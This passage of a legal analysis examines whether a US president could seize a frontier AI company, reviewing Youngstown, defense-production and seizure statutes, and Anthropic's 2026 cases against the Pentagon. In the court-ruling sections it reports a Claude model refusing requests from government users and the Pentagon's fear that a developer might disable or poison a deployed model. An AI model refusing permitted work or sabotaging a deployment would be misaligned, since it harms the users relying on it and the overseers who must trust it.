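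The Court held that a 1977 emergency powers law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, plainly authorized the president to cancel the attachments, which put the cancellation in Jackson's highest category. No statute authorized him to suspend lawsuits in American courts, but the Court upheld the suspension because presidents had long settled citizens' claims against foreign governments, with at least ten binding settlements since 1952, and Congress had repeatedly passed laws to distribute the proceeds. The Court treated that record as Congress's implied approval. Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote the opinion, also described Jackson's categories as points on a spectrum. He wrote that Congress cannot foresee every situation, especially in foreign policy and national security, so its failure to grant a power does not necessarily mean it disapproves.

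Congress's silence doesn't necessarily mean consent, since its members may disagree, run out of time or expect a veto. A president who had seized an AI company would still cite *Dames & Moore* to argue that silence implied consent. But the evidence of consent in that case was much stronger than silence alone, because Congress had built a claims commission around the practice of presidents settling claims. Nothing similar supports seizing companies without a statute. The Supreme Court also stressed that its decision was narrow and said it was not recognizing a general presidential power to settle claims.

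Three later cases show how much depends on the category. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court struck down President George W. Bush's military commissions for detainees at Guantanamo Bay because they broke rules that Congress had set, even though Congress had authorized force against al-Qaeda. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), Bush had ordered state courts to obey an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. The Court found no comparable history of presidents doing this and refused to extend *Dames & Moore*. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), however, the Court sided with a president who had defied a statute about how passports should record a birth in Jerusalem, because the power to recognize foreign governments belongs to the president alone. To win on the same ground, a president who seized the example company against Congress's will would have to show that Congress has no authority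 over supplying the military, but the Constitution expressly gives Congress that authority.

The current Supreme Court has shown little interest in widening these exceptions. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that the law Carter had used against Iran does not authorize tariffs. The majority called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow", and three of the six repeated Jackson's warning that emergency powers tend to create emergencies. The government conceded that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and the Court did not decide what the president could do in war. The concession does not apply as clearly to seizures, because the first power the Constitution grants Congress is the power to tax, and no equally plain clause covers who may seize a factory. Still, *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm*, from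 the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, notes that none of the opinions treated foreign affairs as an independent source of presidential power.

The dissenters' reasoning is more favorable to a president, but it relies on statutes. According to Lawfare, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that Congress routinely gives presidents broad discretion in foreign affairs, so courts should not demand especially clear authorization there. A president's lawyers would therefore probably argue that an existing law implies the power to seize, with inherent power as a fallback. The administration still uses Frankfurter's "gloss" argument, and relied on it to defend the January 2026 operation to oust Venezuela's president, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown 'Gloss' Idea* (2026). But presidents have a much longer history of sending troops abroad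 without Congress than of seizing businesses at home.

### The example company in peacetime

Suppose the country is at peace and no statute authorizes a takeover. After the example company turns the military down, the president orders the defense secretary to occupy its offices and run the company.

The company would argue that this belongs in Jackson's lowest category. Congress has legislated on how the government may get supplies from unwilling producers, and one of the laws Clark cited, which allows the seizure of plants whose owners refuse compulsory defense orders, is still in force. Congress also let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse in 1953. Whether any current law covers an AI model is a separate question, but a president who ignored the procedures in those laws would be repeating Truman's mistake. In one respect the president's position would be weaker than in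 the steel case, because Truman intervened in a labor dispute, while here the owner is refusing to supply the government, which is the problem the compulsory-order law addresses.

Government lawyers would answer that Congress has never voted on seizing AI companies, because the 1947 vote concerned strikes and legislators had industries like steel and coal in mind. This is a fair point and might persuade a judge that the case belongs in the zone of twilight. A bill that simply fails to pass, as Senator Sanders's plan for public shares may, would be much weaker evidence of Congress's will than the 1947 vote.

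Even in the zone of twilight, though, the example company would very probably win. The president still needs some power to rely on, and five justices agreed in 1952 that command of the armed forces does not include a power to take over industry to keep it producing. Necessity would also be harder to show than in 1952. Vinson defended the seizure of nearly a whole industry, and said that the Court did not have to consider the seizure of "even a single industrial plant". If the Pentagon can buy a model from one of the company's competitors, a judge will ask why it needs this one.

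A company challenging a seizure would have to plead its case carefully, because under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) a claim that the president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Anthropic's *Youngstown* claim failed in 2026, though the government had not seized anything from it.

jhallard also assumes that a determined government could fall back on emergency powers. Truman tried that during a war, with the defense secretary swearing that soldiers' lives depended on it. When he lost, he gave the mills back.

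### The example company in a declared war

Suppose Congress has declared war on another country and the president gives the same order. The declaration matters because Congress never declared the Korean War, and a conflict that a president starts alone has no declaration either. The D.C. Circuit took an "active military conflict" into account in Anthropic's case in April 2026, but in Jackson's view a president cannot gain the power to seize property at home merely by sending troops into such a conflict.

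How much a declaration of war adds to the president's power would depend partly on its wording. When Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, it pledged "all of the resources of the country" to winning the war. A president's lawyers would argue that similar words implicitly authorized a seizure, placing it in Jackson's highest category. They could cite the six seizures Roosevelt made between that declaration and the passage of the 1943 seizure law.

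The company's lawyers would argue that Congress would not have needed to pass the 1943 law if the declaration of war had been enough. The Supreme Court never ruled on those six seizures, and the appeals court that upheld Roosevelt's later seizure of the retailer Montgomery Ward relied on the 1943 law. *Hamdan* also suggests that Congress's existing rules remain binding after it authorizes a war, so a president who bypassed a seizure procedure could still fall into the lowest category.

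A declaration of war that said nothing about industry would most likely leave the case in the zone of twilight, and the president's chances would be much better than in peacetime. The question may never arise in practice, because a declaration of war brings standing wartime statutes into effect, and a Congress willing to declare war would probably pass a seizure law if the president asked for one.

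### The example company during an imminent attack

In the last version, a hostile state has stolen a copy of the example company's newest model. Intelligence agencies believe the state will use it within hours to attack the electricity grid, and Congress cannot meet in time. The president sends officers to take a copy of the weights, so that government engineers can work out what the stolen model can do, and to shut down servers the thieves may still control.

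The company might well cooperate, since it is a victim of the theft. If it refused, the president would have a strong case. Burton expressly left undecided what a president may do in such a catastrophe, and Clark's test of gravity supports the president. *United States v. Russell* (1872) concerned three river steamers that army officers took during the Civil War. The Supreme Court accepted that in extreme necessity, in war or in the face of immediate public danger, officers may take private property without the owner's consent, and that the government must pay for it in full.

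Most lawyers would place this seizure at the end of the zone of twilight most favorable to the president. Some would go further and say that repelling a sudden attack is the president's own responsibility, so even a statute could not prevent the seizure, as in *Zivotofsky*. Others would object that *Russell* concerned boats in an area of combat, and that a software company's office is far from any such area. Lawyers would also disagree about whether a cyberattack on the grid counts as an attack in the constitutional sense if nobody has fired a weapon.

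An emergency has to be real to justify a seizure, and courts have been willing to check whether it was. During the war with Mexico, an army officer seized a trader's wagons, and in *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852) the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against the officer personally because there had been no emergency. Congress later paid the judgment. An AI company would have a harder time disproving a threat if the evidence were secret.

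The emergency would also limit what the government could take. The attackers already have their copy, so controlling the company would not take it from them. Officers could justify examining the weights and closing off the compromised servers, but not replacing the board or ordering engineers to remove the model's usage limits for unrelated military work, because neither would help stop the attack. A careful president would follow Frankfurter's hint and write an order that expires within days unless Congress extends it. If the officers were still running the company a month after the danger had passed, the president would need a statute, as Truman did.

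## Whether existing statutes already permit a takeover

A president who cannot rely on inherent power needs a statute, and several old ones let the government give orders to private companies or occupy their plants. None clearly lets the president take ownership of an AI company. The closest fit is a 1948 law that lets the government occupy and run the plant of a company that refuses to fill a military order, but Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, is better suited to ordering a company's product than to taking over the company.

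### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the act in 1950, soon after North Korea invaded South Korea. Title II let the president requisition private property for the national defense, according to Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. With that power, a president could take the example company's equipment and would have a fair argument for taking a copy of its weights. But Congress let Title II expire in 1953, along with the titles on wages and prices and on labor disputes.

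Title III, one of the Defense Production Act's three remaining titles, lets the government expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies, but no company has to accept the money. The Trump administration has recently spent it on energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for coal plants, out of a $1 billion fund. The whole fund would buy 0.2% of the example company. But officials found that gas pipelines were critical to national defense, and they could easily make the same finding about a frontier model.

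Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information. President Biden used this power to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, under an order that the government has since rescinded. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that this precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all. But requiring developers to report on their weights is much less intrusive than requiring them to hand the weights over.

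Title I lets the president require a company to put contracts that are "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of all its other work. To secure that priority, the president may also "require acceptance and performance" of the contracts by anyone the president finds capable of performing them. Agencies use the priority power routinely, including for software. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates used it to get reinforced steel for mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq ahead of other buyers. The example company would have to serve the Pentagon first, but it would keep its managers, its weights and its other customers.

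The president may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities in such manner, upon such conditions" as the president thinks the national defense requires. Officials used this power to ration aluminum and copper in the Korean War and have seldom used it since. Its wording is broad enough that a president might try to "allocate" the example company's facilities to the Pentagon and deny that this was a seizure. The act's history is good evidence against that reading, because Congress put allocation and requisition in separate titles in 1950 and dropped only requisition three years later. A court would probably be reluctant to interpret the allocation power as including requisition.

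The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) adds that before using Title I, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. But the statute requires those findings only for orders that control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. A president would need them to ration advanced chips among all AI developers, but probably not to order a single company to supply its model.

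As of December 5, 2026, these powers were still in force. They had been due to expire on September 30, but a provision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the date to December 11. The president signed it on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). If Congress does not act by December 11, Title I will lapse and the government will lose its most practical tool against an unwilling developer.

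A bill that the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April would renew the act until September 2031. It would also limit the use of Title I to national emergencies declared by the president, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict the president. But it might not restrict a determined president much, because presidents declare national emergencies by proclamation and dozens are in effect at any time.

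### The February ultimatum

The Pentagon was already using Claude when the dispute began, under a contract that incorporated Anthropic's usage policy. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. That language conflicted with the two limits Anthropic refused to drop. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

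Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who used to advise the Justice Department on national security law, published his analysis the next day. He thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, and that Title I's reach depended on what the Pentagon demanded. The Pentagon might demand the existing Claude without the contractual limits, or demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the restraint built into the model.

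The government has a respectable argument that it can demand the existing model on new terms. Claude without the usage policy has the same weights and abilities, and the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president chooses seems to cover terms of sale. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers no one a version without them. It could also cite a Commerce Department regulation that lets a company reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, although the department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thought neither side was certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power somewhat favored the government. In August, the California court found that the policy was purely contractual on the national security version of Claude, which also helps the government because it makes the policy harder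 to describe as part of the product.

Retraining is harder for the government to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies accept orders for things they don't ordinarily supply. The same Commerce regulation lets companies refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", again unless the department directs otherwise. Title I's wording also supports Baker, because it lets the president make companies accept contracts in order to secure priority over other customers, and priority makes most sense for something a company already sells. The government's best answer is that the act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology, which could describe retraining.

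Rozenshtein compares a retraining order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because the government wanted an authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a law that fills gaps in court procedure, while the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel. The government would therefore start from a stronger position than the FBI did. A retraining order would also face the objection that it compels speech.

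The Pentagon could also have demanded a copy of the weights. The example company sells access to its model but does not give out copies, so an order for a copy would face much the same objection as an order to retrain. The act's definition of "materials" covers technical information only if it is ancillary to using a product, and the weights are the product. Title I also excludes contracts of employment, so the president could not use it to order researchers to work for the government.

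A developer that defied a valid order would risk criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. But he thought Hegseth might not need to win the case, because a credible threat can make a company give in. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

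While threatening to use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth was also calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. It is hard to argue that a product is both too dangerous to buy and so essential that its maker must supply it. That Friday, the government excluded Anthropic from federal business and did not invoke the act, so no court has ruled on any of these arguments. Senators Warren and Kim had warned that using the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

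### Occupying a plant that refuses an order

The strongest seizure power available in peacetime is in the Selective Service Act of 1948, better known for the military draft. Truman could have used it in the steel crisis but did not. The provision is now codified at 50 U.S.C. § 3816.

The government must place an order before it can take over a facility. An agency may order "articles or materials" from anyone who operates "a plant, mine, or other facility" capable of producing them, if Congress has authorized the government to buy them "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" and the president decides that national security requires prompt delivery. The agency must tell the company that it is using this section. If the company refuses, or fails to deliver the right kind or quality on time, the president may "take immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility of such person"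 and have an agency operate it to produce what the government requires. The United States pays fair and just compensation for the goods and rent for the plant. An executive who willfully refuses to fill the order can go to prison for up to three years.

The section does not require a war or emergency. It also covers new products better than Title I does, because a plant counts as capable of producing an article if the president determines that it can be readily converted to do so. A government lawyer would argue that a developer's training systems can be readily converted from producing a restrained model to producing an unrestrained one.

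For orders over $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days of continuous session, during which either house can block the order. If jhallard is right that a copied model may fall behind the market within a quarter, that wait could use up most of the model's useful life. The one-house veto is almost certainly invalid, because the Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). A judge would then have to decide whether Congress would have granted the power to place large orders without that check.

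The $25 million limit applies to the price of the order, not the value of the plant. Read literally, the section would let a president order $20 million of access to a $500 billion company's model and take possession of the company's facilities if it refused. A judge might well treat that as an evasion of the limit, but the text does not obviously forbid it.

The example company's best defense is that it doesn't make "articles". In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court considered digital models of teeth sent electronically from Pakistan to Texas. It held, by two votes to one, that "articles" in a 1930 tariff law meant material things and did not include the transmitted files. That decision does not control the meaning of a 1948 military law, but the two laws use the same word and were passed 18 years apart. The government could try to avoid this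 problem by ordering the weights on a hard drive, which is a material thing. The company would answer that the government wants the numbers stored on the drive, not the drive itself. It would also point out that the Defense Production Act now covers "services" as well as materials, while this section of the 1948 law does not mention services.

"Facility" is a broader word than "plant" or "mine", and could cover a research office. But courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it, which would limit "other facility" to industrial sites. Ownership is a further problem for the government, because the section covers the facilities "of such person", meaning the company that refused the order. The example company rents its data centers, and its landlords have not refused an order. If cloud companies run the machines, officers might take possession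 only of office equipment, such as desks and laptops, and have to place separate orders with the owners of the machines.

Even a successful seizure would be narrower than nationalization, because the government would pay rent as a tenant and the shareholders would keep their shares. A 1991 executive order, reproduced in the U.S. Code, lets the commerce secretary place most orders under this section once the defense secretary has found a need, but not take possession of property, so a defense secretary who wanted the example company's offices would need the president to act.

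### Powers that depend on war

Two similar laws are easier to use against a company in wartime. One, section 4882 of Title 10 (formerly section 2538), applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". The president may then order necessary products or materials from a company if they are of a type it makes or could make. If the company refuses, the president can seize any plant that makes weapons or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or that officials think could readily make them, according to CustomsMobile's July 2026 copy of the law. The owner receives fair and just rent, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4882*.

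For the example company, this statute favors the government in two ways that the 1948 law does not. It has no 60-day wait for expensive orders, and its term "products" covers software more naturally than "articles" does. But its seizure clause covers plants for "manufacturing", and a company that trains models could argue that it does not manufacture anything. The statute does not define "imminent", so a president who expected a war over Taiwan might invoke the statute before any fighting began, and judges might be reluctant to contradict the president about how close a war was.

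A 1917 law, section 82 of Title 50, goes further, but only in wartime. It lets the president "requisition and take over" all or part of any factory for the government to use or operate, even if the owner has never refused an order and has no government contract. The U.S. Code defines "factory" to include a building used for manufacture, assembly, construction "or any process". Training a model is a process, so a data center might qualify as a factory on a literal reading.

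The law's subject matter is a bigger obstacle. Congress wrote it to procure ships and war material, and defined war material as weapons, supplies and equipment for ships and airplanes, and whatever goes into producing them. A model that guides drones fits that definition better than a general chatbot. Payment is also slow, because the president sets the compensation, and an owner who objects receives half of that amount and must sue for the rest. If the president valued the example company's facilities at $100 billion, an owner who objected could collect $50 billion at first.

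### Foreign property and communications networks

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) authorizes the widest range of actions of any of these statutes. After declaring an emergency over a threat with its "source in whole or substantial part outside the United States", the president may block, regulate, "direct and compel" or prohibit transactions. But the power covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", and the example company is American.

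Government lawyers could look for a foreign connection. Suppose a foreign state's investment fund owns 5% of the example company. The president could freeze the fund's shares and stop it from voting them. Claiming control of the whole company because one investor is foreign would go much further. Freezing the shares also would not transfer ownership of them. IEEPA allows the president to confiscate property outright only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, and only from foreigners whom the president finds responsible, which clearly excludes an American developer that turns down a military contract.

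The president could still use IEEPA to hurt the example company by cutting off its foreign customers or investors. But Congress barred the president from using the act to regulate the import or export of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, a foreign-owned app. A developer whose model sends text to users abroad would make a similar argument.

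Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the government close any "facility or station for wire communication", or take over its "use or control" along with its equipment, if the president proclaims a state or threat of war. For radio stations, any proclaimed national emergency is enough. The government must pay just compensation. As under the 1917 law, an owner who rejects the amount the president sets gets part of it at once and can sue for more, but here the initial share is 75%.

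The section gives the president a much better claim to the fiber-optic lines between data centers than to the data centers themselves. Control of the lines would be enough to take a model offline but not to run it. The act defines wire communication to include services "incidental to" sending messages, and Claude and its competitors answer users over cables. On the broadest reading, the data centers that run the example company's model are therefore communication facilities, and control of their equipment would include the servers that hold the weights. But that reading would also cover every bank, shop and newspaper with a website, and Congress in 1934 was regulating companies that carry other people's messages.

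### Using inventions and code without permission

28 U.S.C. 1498 limits what a patent owner can ask a court to do when the government uses an invention without a license. The owner cannot get an injunction and can sue only the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims, for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same limits apply when a contractor uses the invention for the government with its consent. A similar rule covers copyright.

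For the example company, this means that the Pentagon could hire a competitor to use its patented training methods, and no judge would stop either of them. The same goes for copyrighted code that the government already has. But the section gives officials no power to enter an office or demand a file, and a frontier developer protects its most valuable property mainly by keeping it secret. A competitor can learn how an invention works from a published patent, but it would have to obtain secret weights before it could use them. Copyright protection for weights is also doubtful, since an automated process sets the numbers and American copyright law requires a human author. The government would therefore need another law to take the company's secret property, though this section would help it keep using what it had taken.

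### The major questions doctrine

Several of these laws could cover an AI company if a judge read a word such as "facility" or "allocate" broadly. The major questions doctrine weighs against such a reading because it requires clear authorization from Congress for executive decisions of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which rejected a broad plan to move power plants away from coal. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court relied partly on the doctrine to reject the cancellation of about $430 billion in student loans under a law that let the education secretary "waive or modify" loan rules. A takeover of the example company would involve a similar sum.

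Only three of the six justices in the majority used the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources*, the ruling against President Trump's tariffs, so Rozenshtein is only partly right to describe the case as a use of it. The Court decided the case on February 20, 2026, four days before Hegseth's ultimatum. All six agreed that IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax it. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied partly on the doctrine and saw no exception to it for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, and Justice Kavanaugh has written that the Court has not applied it to national security either.

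The doctrine had only three votes in the tariff case, and a president would invoke national security to escape it. But the example company probably wouldn't need to rely on it. IEEPA lists many specific powers, and the six justices were unwilling to read a huge additional one into a general verb. On the same approach, it would be hard to read a power to seize companies into the word "allocate", especially after Congress dropped the title that dealt with requisitions.

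The doctrine is weaker against the 1948 plant-seizure law, because Congress plainly authorized presidents to occupy the plants of companies that refuse orders. The dispute would be about whether an AI developer is the kind of company the law covers. The doctrine is weaker still against a narrower demand, such as an order for priority access to an existing model, because agencies have used Title I for priority orders since 1950.

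| Statute | What it reaches | Trigger | Payment | Weakest point for the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Priority for federal orders; allocation of materials, services and facilities | The president finds it necessary or appropriate for national defense | Contract price | No clear power to demand a new product or seize a company; expires December 11, 2026, unless renewed |
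| Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | Possession and operation of a plant, mine or other facility | The owner refuses or fails to fill an order for the armed forces | Fair and just compensation; rent for the plant | A model may not be an "article", and rented data centers belong to others |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 (formerly 2538) | Compulsory orders; possession of plants that make military supplies | War or imminent war, and refusal of an order | Fair and just compensation; rent for the plant | Covers plants for "manufacturing" |
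| 50 U.S.C. 82 | Any factory or part of one | War; no refusal needed | Just compensation, half of the president's figure at first if the owner objects | Written for ships, aircraft and their supplies |
| IEEPA | Transactions in property with a foreign interest | Declared emergency over a threat from abroad | None specified | The company is American, and freezing property does not transfer it |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Use, control or closure of wire and radio facilities | Proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, any national emergency | Just compensation, 75% of the president's figure at first if the owner objects | An AI developer does not carry other people's messages |
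| 28 U.S.C. 1498 | Government use of patents and copyrights | Use without a license | Reasonable and entire compensation | No power to obtain secret weights |

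## What the courts decided in Anthropic's 2026 cases against the Pentagon

No court has ruled on a federal takeover of an AI company. The closest cases are two that Anthropic filed on March 9, 2026, after the government stopped buying its products and labeled it a supply chain risk. The judges had to decide what officials may do to a developer that won't accept the military's terms. Anthropic mostly won in California in August and lost in Washington in September.

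### How one dispute reached two courts

The military began using Claude in 2024 under terms that already included the two disputed usage limits. The Pentagon does not seem to have found them alarming at first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That fall, the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two disputed limits, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

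Dario Amodei publicly rejected Hegseth's ultimatum on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump posted the order to federal agencies on Truth Social, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the contractor ban and the coming designation on X. The formal designation is dated March 3.

The supply chain risk designation came in two letters, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. One cited 10 U.S.C. 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect national security systems, such as those that control weapons or gather intelligence. The other cited 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on the government's purchases of information technology. Only the D.C. Circuit may review an exclusion under the 2018 law, and a challenge must be filed there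 within 60 days. Anthropic took the rest of the dispute, including the two social media posts, to a trial court in San Francisco.

The two courts disagreed partly because the two statutes define the risk differently. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Section 4713 concerns the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. A supplier that openly declines certain work is certainly a person, but it is hard to call it an adversary for that reason.

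### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that suspended both posts and the section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. On August 27 she granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

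The government argued that this was a contract dispute and involved no speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been publicly debating how the military should use AI, and such debate stays protected even when it grows out of contract talks. She found the motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "corporate virtue-signaling" in a post. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

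The government's best reply was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the new contract term. But the two usage limits had also been in place for years, and nobody had called them a security risk. The government also weakened its argument by telling the court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. On that theory, signing would not have protected the company, so its refusal to sign could hardly be the only reason the Pentagon acted.

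Lin also doubted that the Pentagon believed its own finding. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin also cited Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act, which was hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

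On due process, Lin relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which the government normally owes a company notice and a chance to respond if it damages the company's reputation and also takes away a legal right. Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work, and learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin cited a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favor of Hesai Technology, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". That ruling required the government to share its unclassified evidence first unless it could show a specific need for urgency.

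With earlier notice, Anthropic could have corrected a basic mistake. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contradict, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the model is on the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it, so Lin saw no emergency that justified acting without warning.

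Lin held that the designation also violated section 3252, which is aimed at covert acts, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The statute required him to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but none of his six letters to congressional committees discussed any. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was not neutral.

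Federal courts can also set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency's reasons do not fit its own record. Almost everything in this record came after Hegseth announced the decision, and Michael wrote his memo one business day later. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. The ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was easier to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it.

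Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the section 3252 designation and the contractor ban set aside. She refused to delay the injunction even for seven days, because the government had been under the preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it.

### Why the *Youngstown* claim failed

Anthropic lost one claim in California. Relying on *Youngstown*, it argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Trump the power to order every agency to stop using its products. Of Anthropic's claims, this was the closest to one the owner of a seized company would bring.

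To support its claim that Trump had exceeded his authority, Anthropic cited four statutory provisions on federal contracting "as examples" and referred to Congress's control over spending. Lin found this insufficient because the company mentioned the statutes only in passing and was not suing over a violation of any particular one. In addition, under *Dalton v. Specter*, exceeding a statute is not in itself a constitutional violation. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump had clearly gone beyond whatever authority the Constitution itself gives a president over such matters, but it had not done so.

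The example company could lose a similar claim if it argued the point as briefly, but it would have much better facts. Trump told his own subordinates what to stop buying, which is plausibly part of running the executive branch. A president who seized the example company would be taking control of private property, as Truman did with the steel mills.

Another part of Lin's ruling would help a seized company. The government objected that a court cannot issue a judgment against the president. Lin answered that Trump was not a defendant, and cited *Youngstown* to support court orders that stop agencies from carrying out a president's unlawful instructions. The example company could likewise sue the officials who came to take over its offices.

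### The ruling in Washington

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful, and they expedited the case. This left one designation suspended and another in force, and contractors still could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

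The same three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, heard argument on May 19. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

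On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Rao joined it. They rejected Anthropic's statutory, due process and free speech arguments.

Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers. By its own account, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that block actions the company wants to prevent. Those restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work as needed.

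These incidents look less serious in Lin's account. She described one case in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the military operation, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the February orders that the company did not object.

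Still, the majority's main point does not depend on either incident. Lin was addressing the fear that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a model, and her evidence on that is strong. Katsas was concerned with the limits that Anthropic openly trains into Claude, which can stop a military user without any sabotage. That concern is hard to fit into the 2018 law, because the government has to describe training a model to decline some tasks as "manipulating" its design so as to deny or disrupt its use. On that reading, the law could apply to almost any frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse something.

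The 2018 law normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but lets an agency head delay both if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. Katsas held that the Pentagon satisfied due process by notifying Anthropic promptly and then giving it a fair opportunity to contest the decision. The government's case is weak on urgency, because the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, and it is hard to see why it could not have waited for Anthropic's reply first.

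The two courts disagreed most directly about speech. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. There is good evidence for this finding, since Hegseth's January directive on "any lawful use" covered every AI supplier and came weeks before he threatened Anthropic. A supplier that refused the term without public comment would probably have lost its place too.

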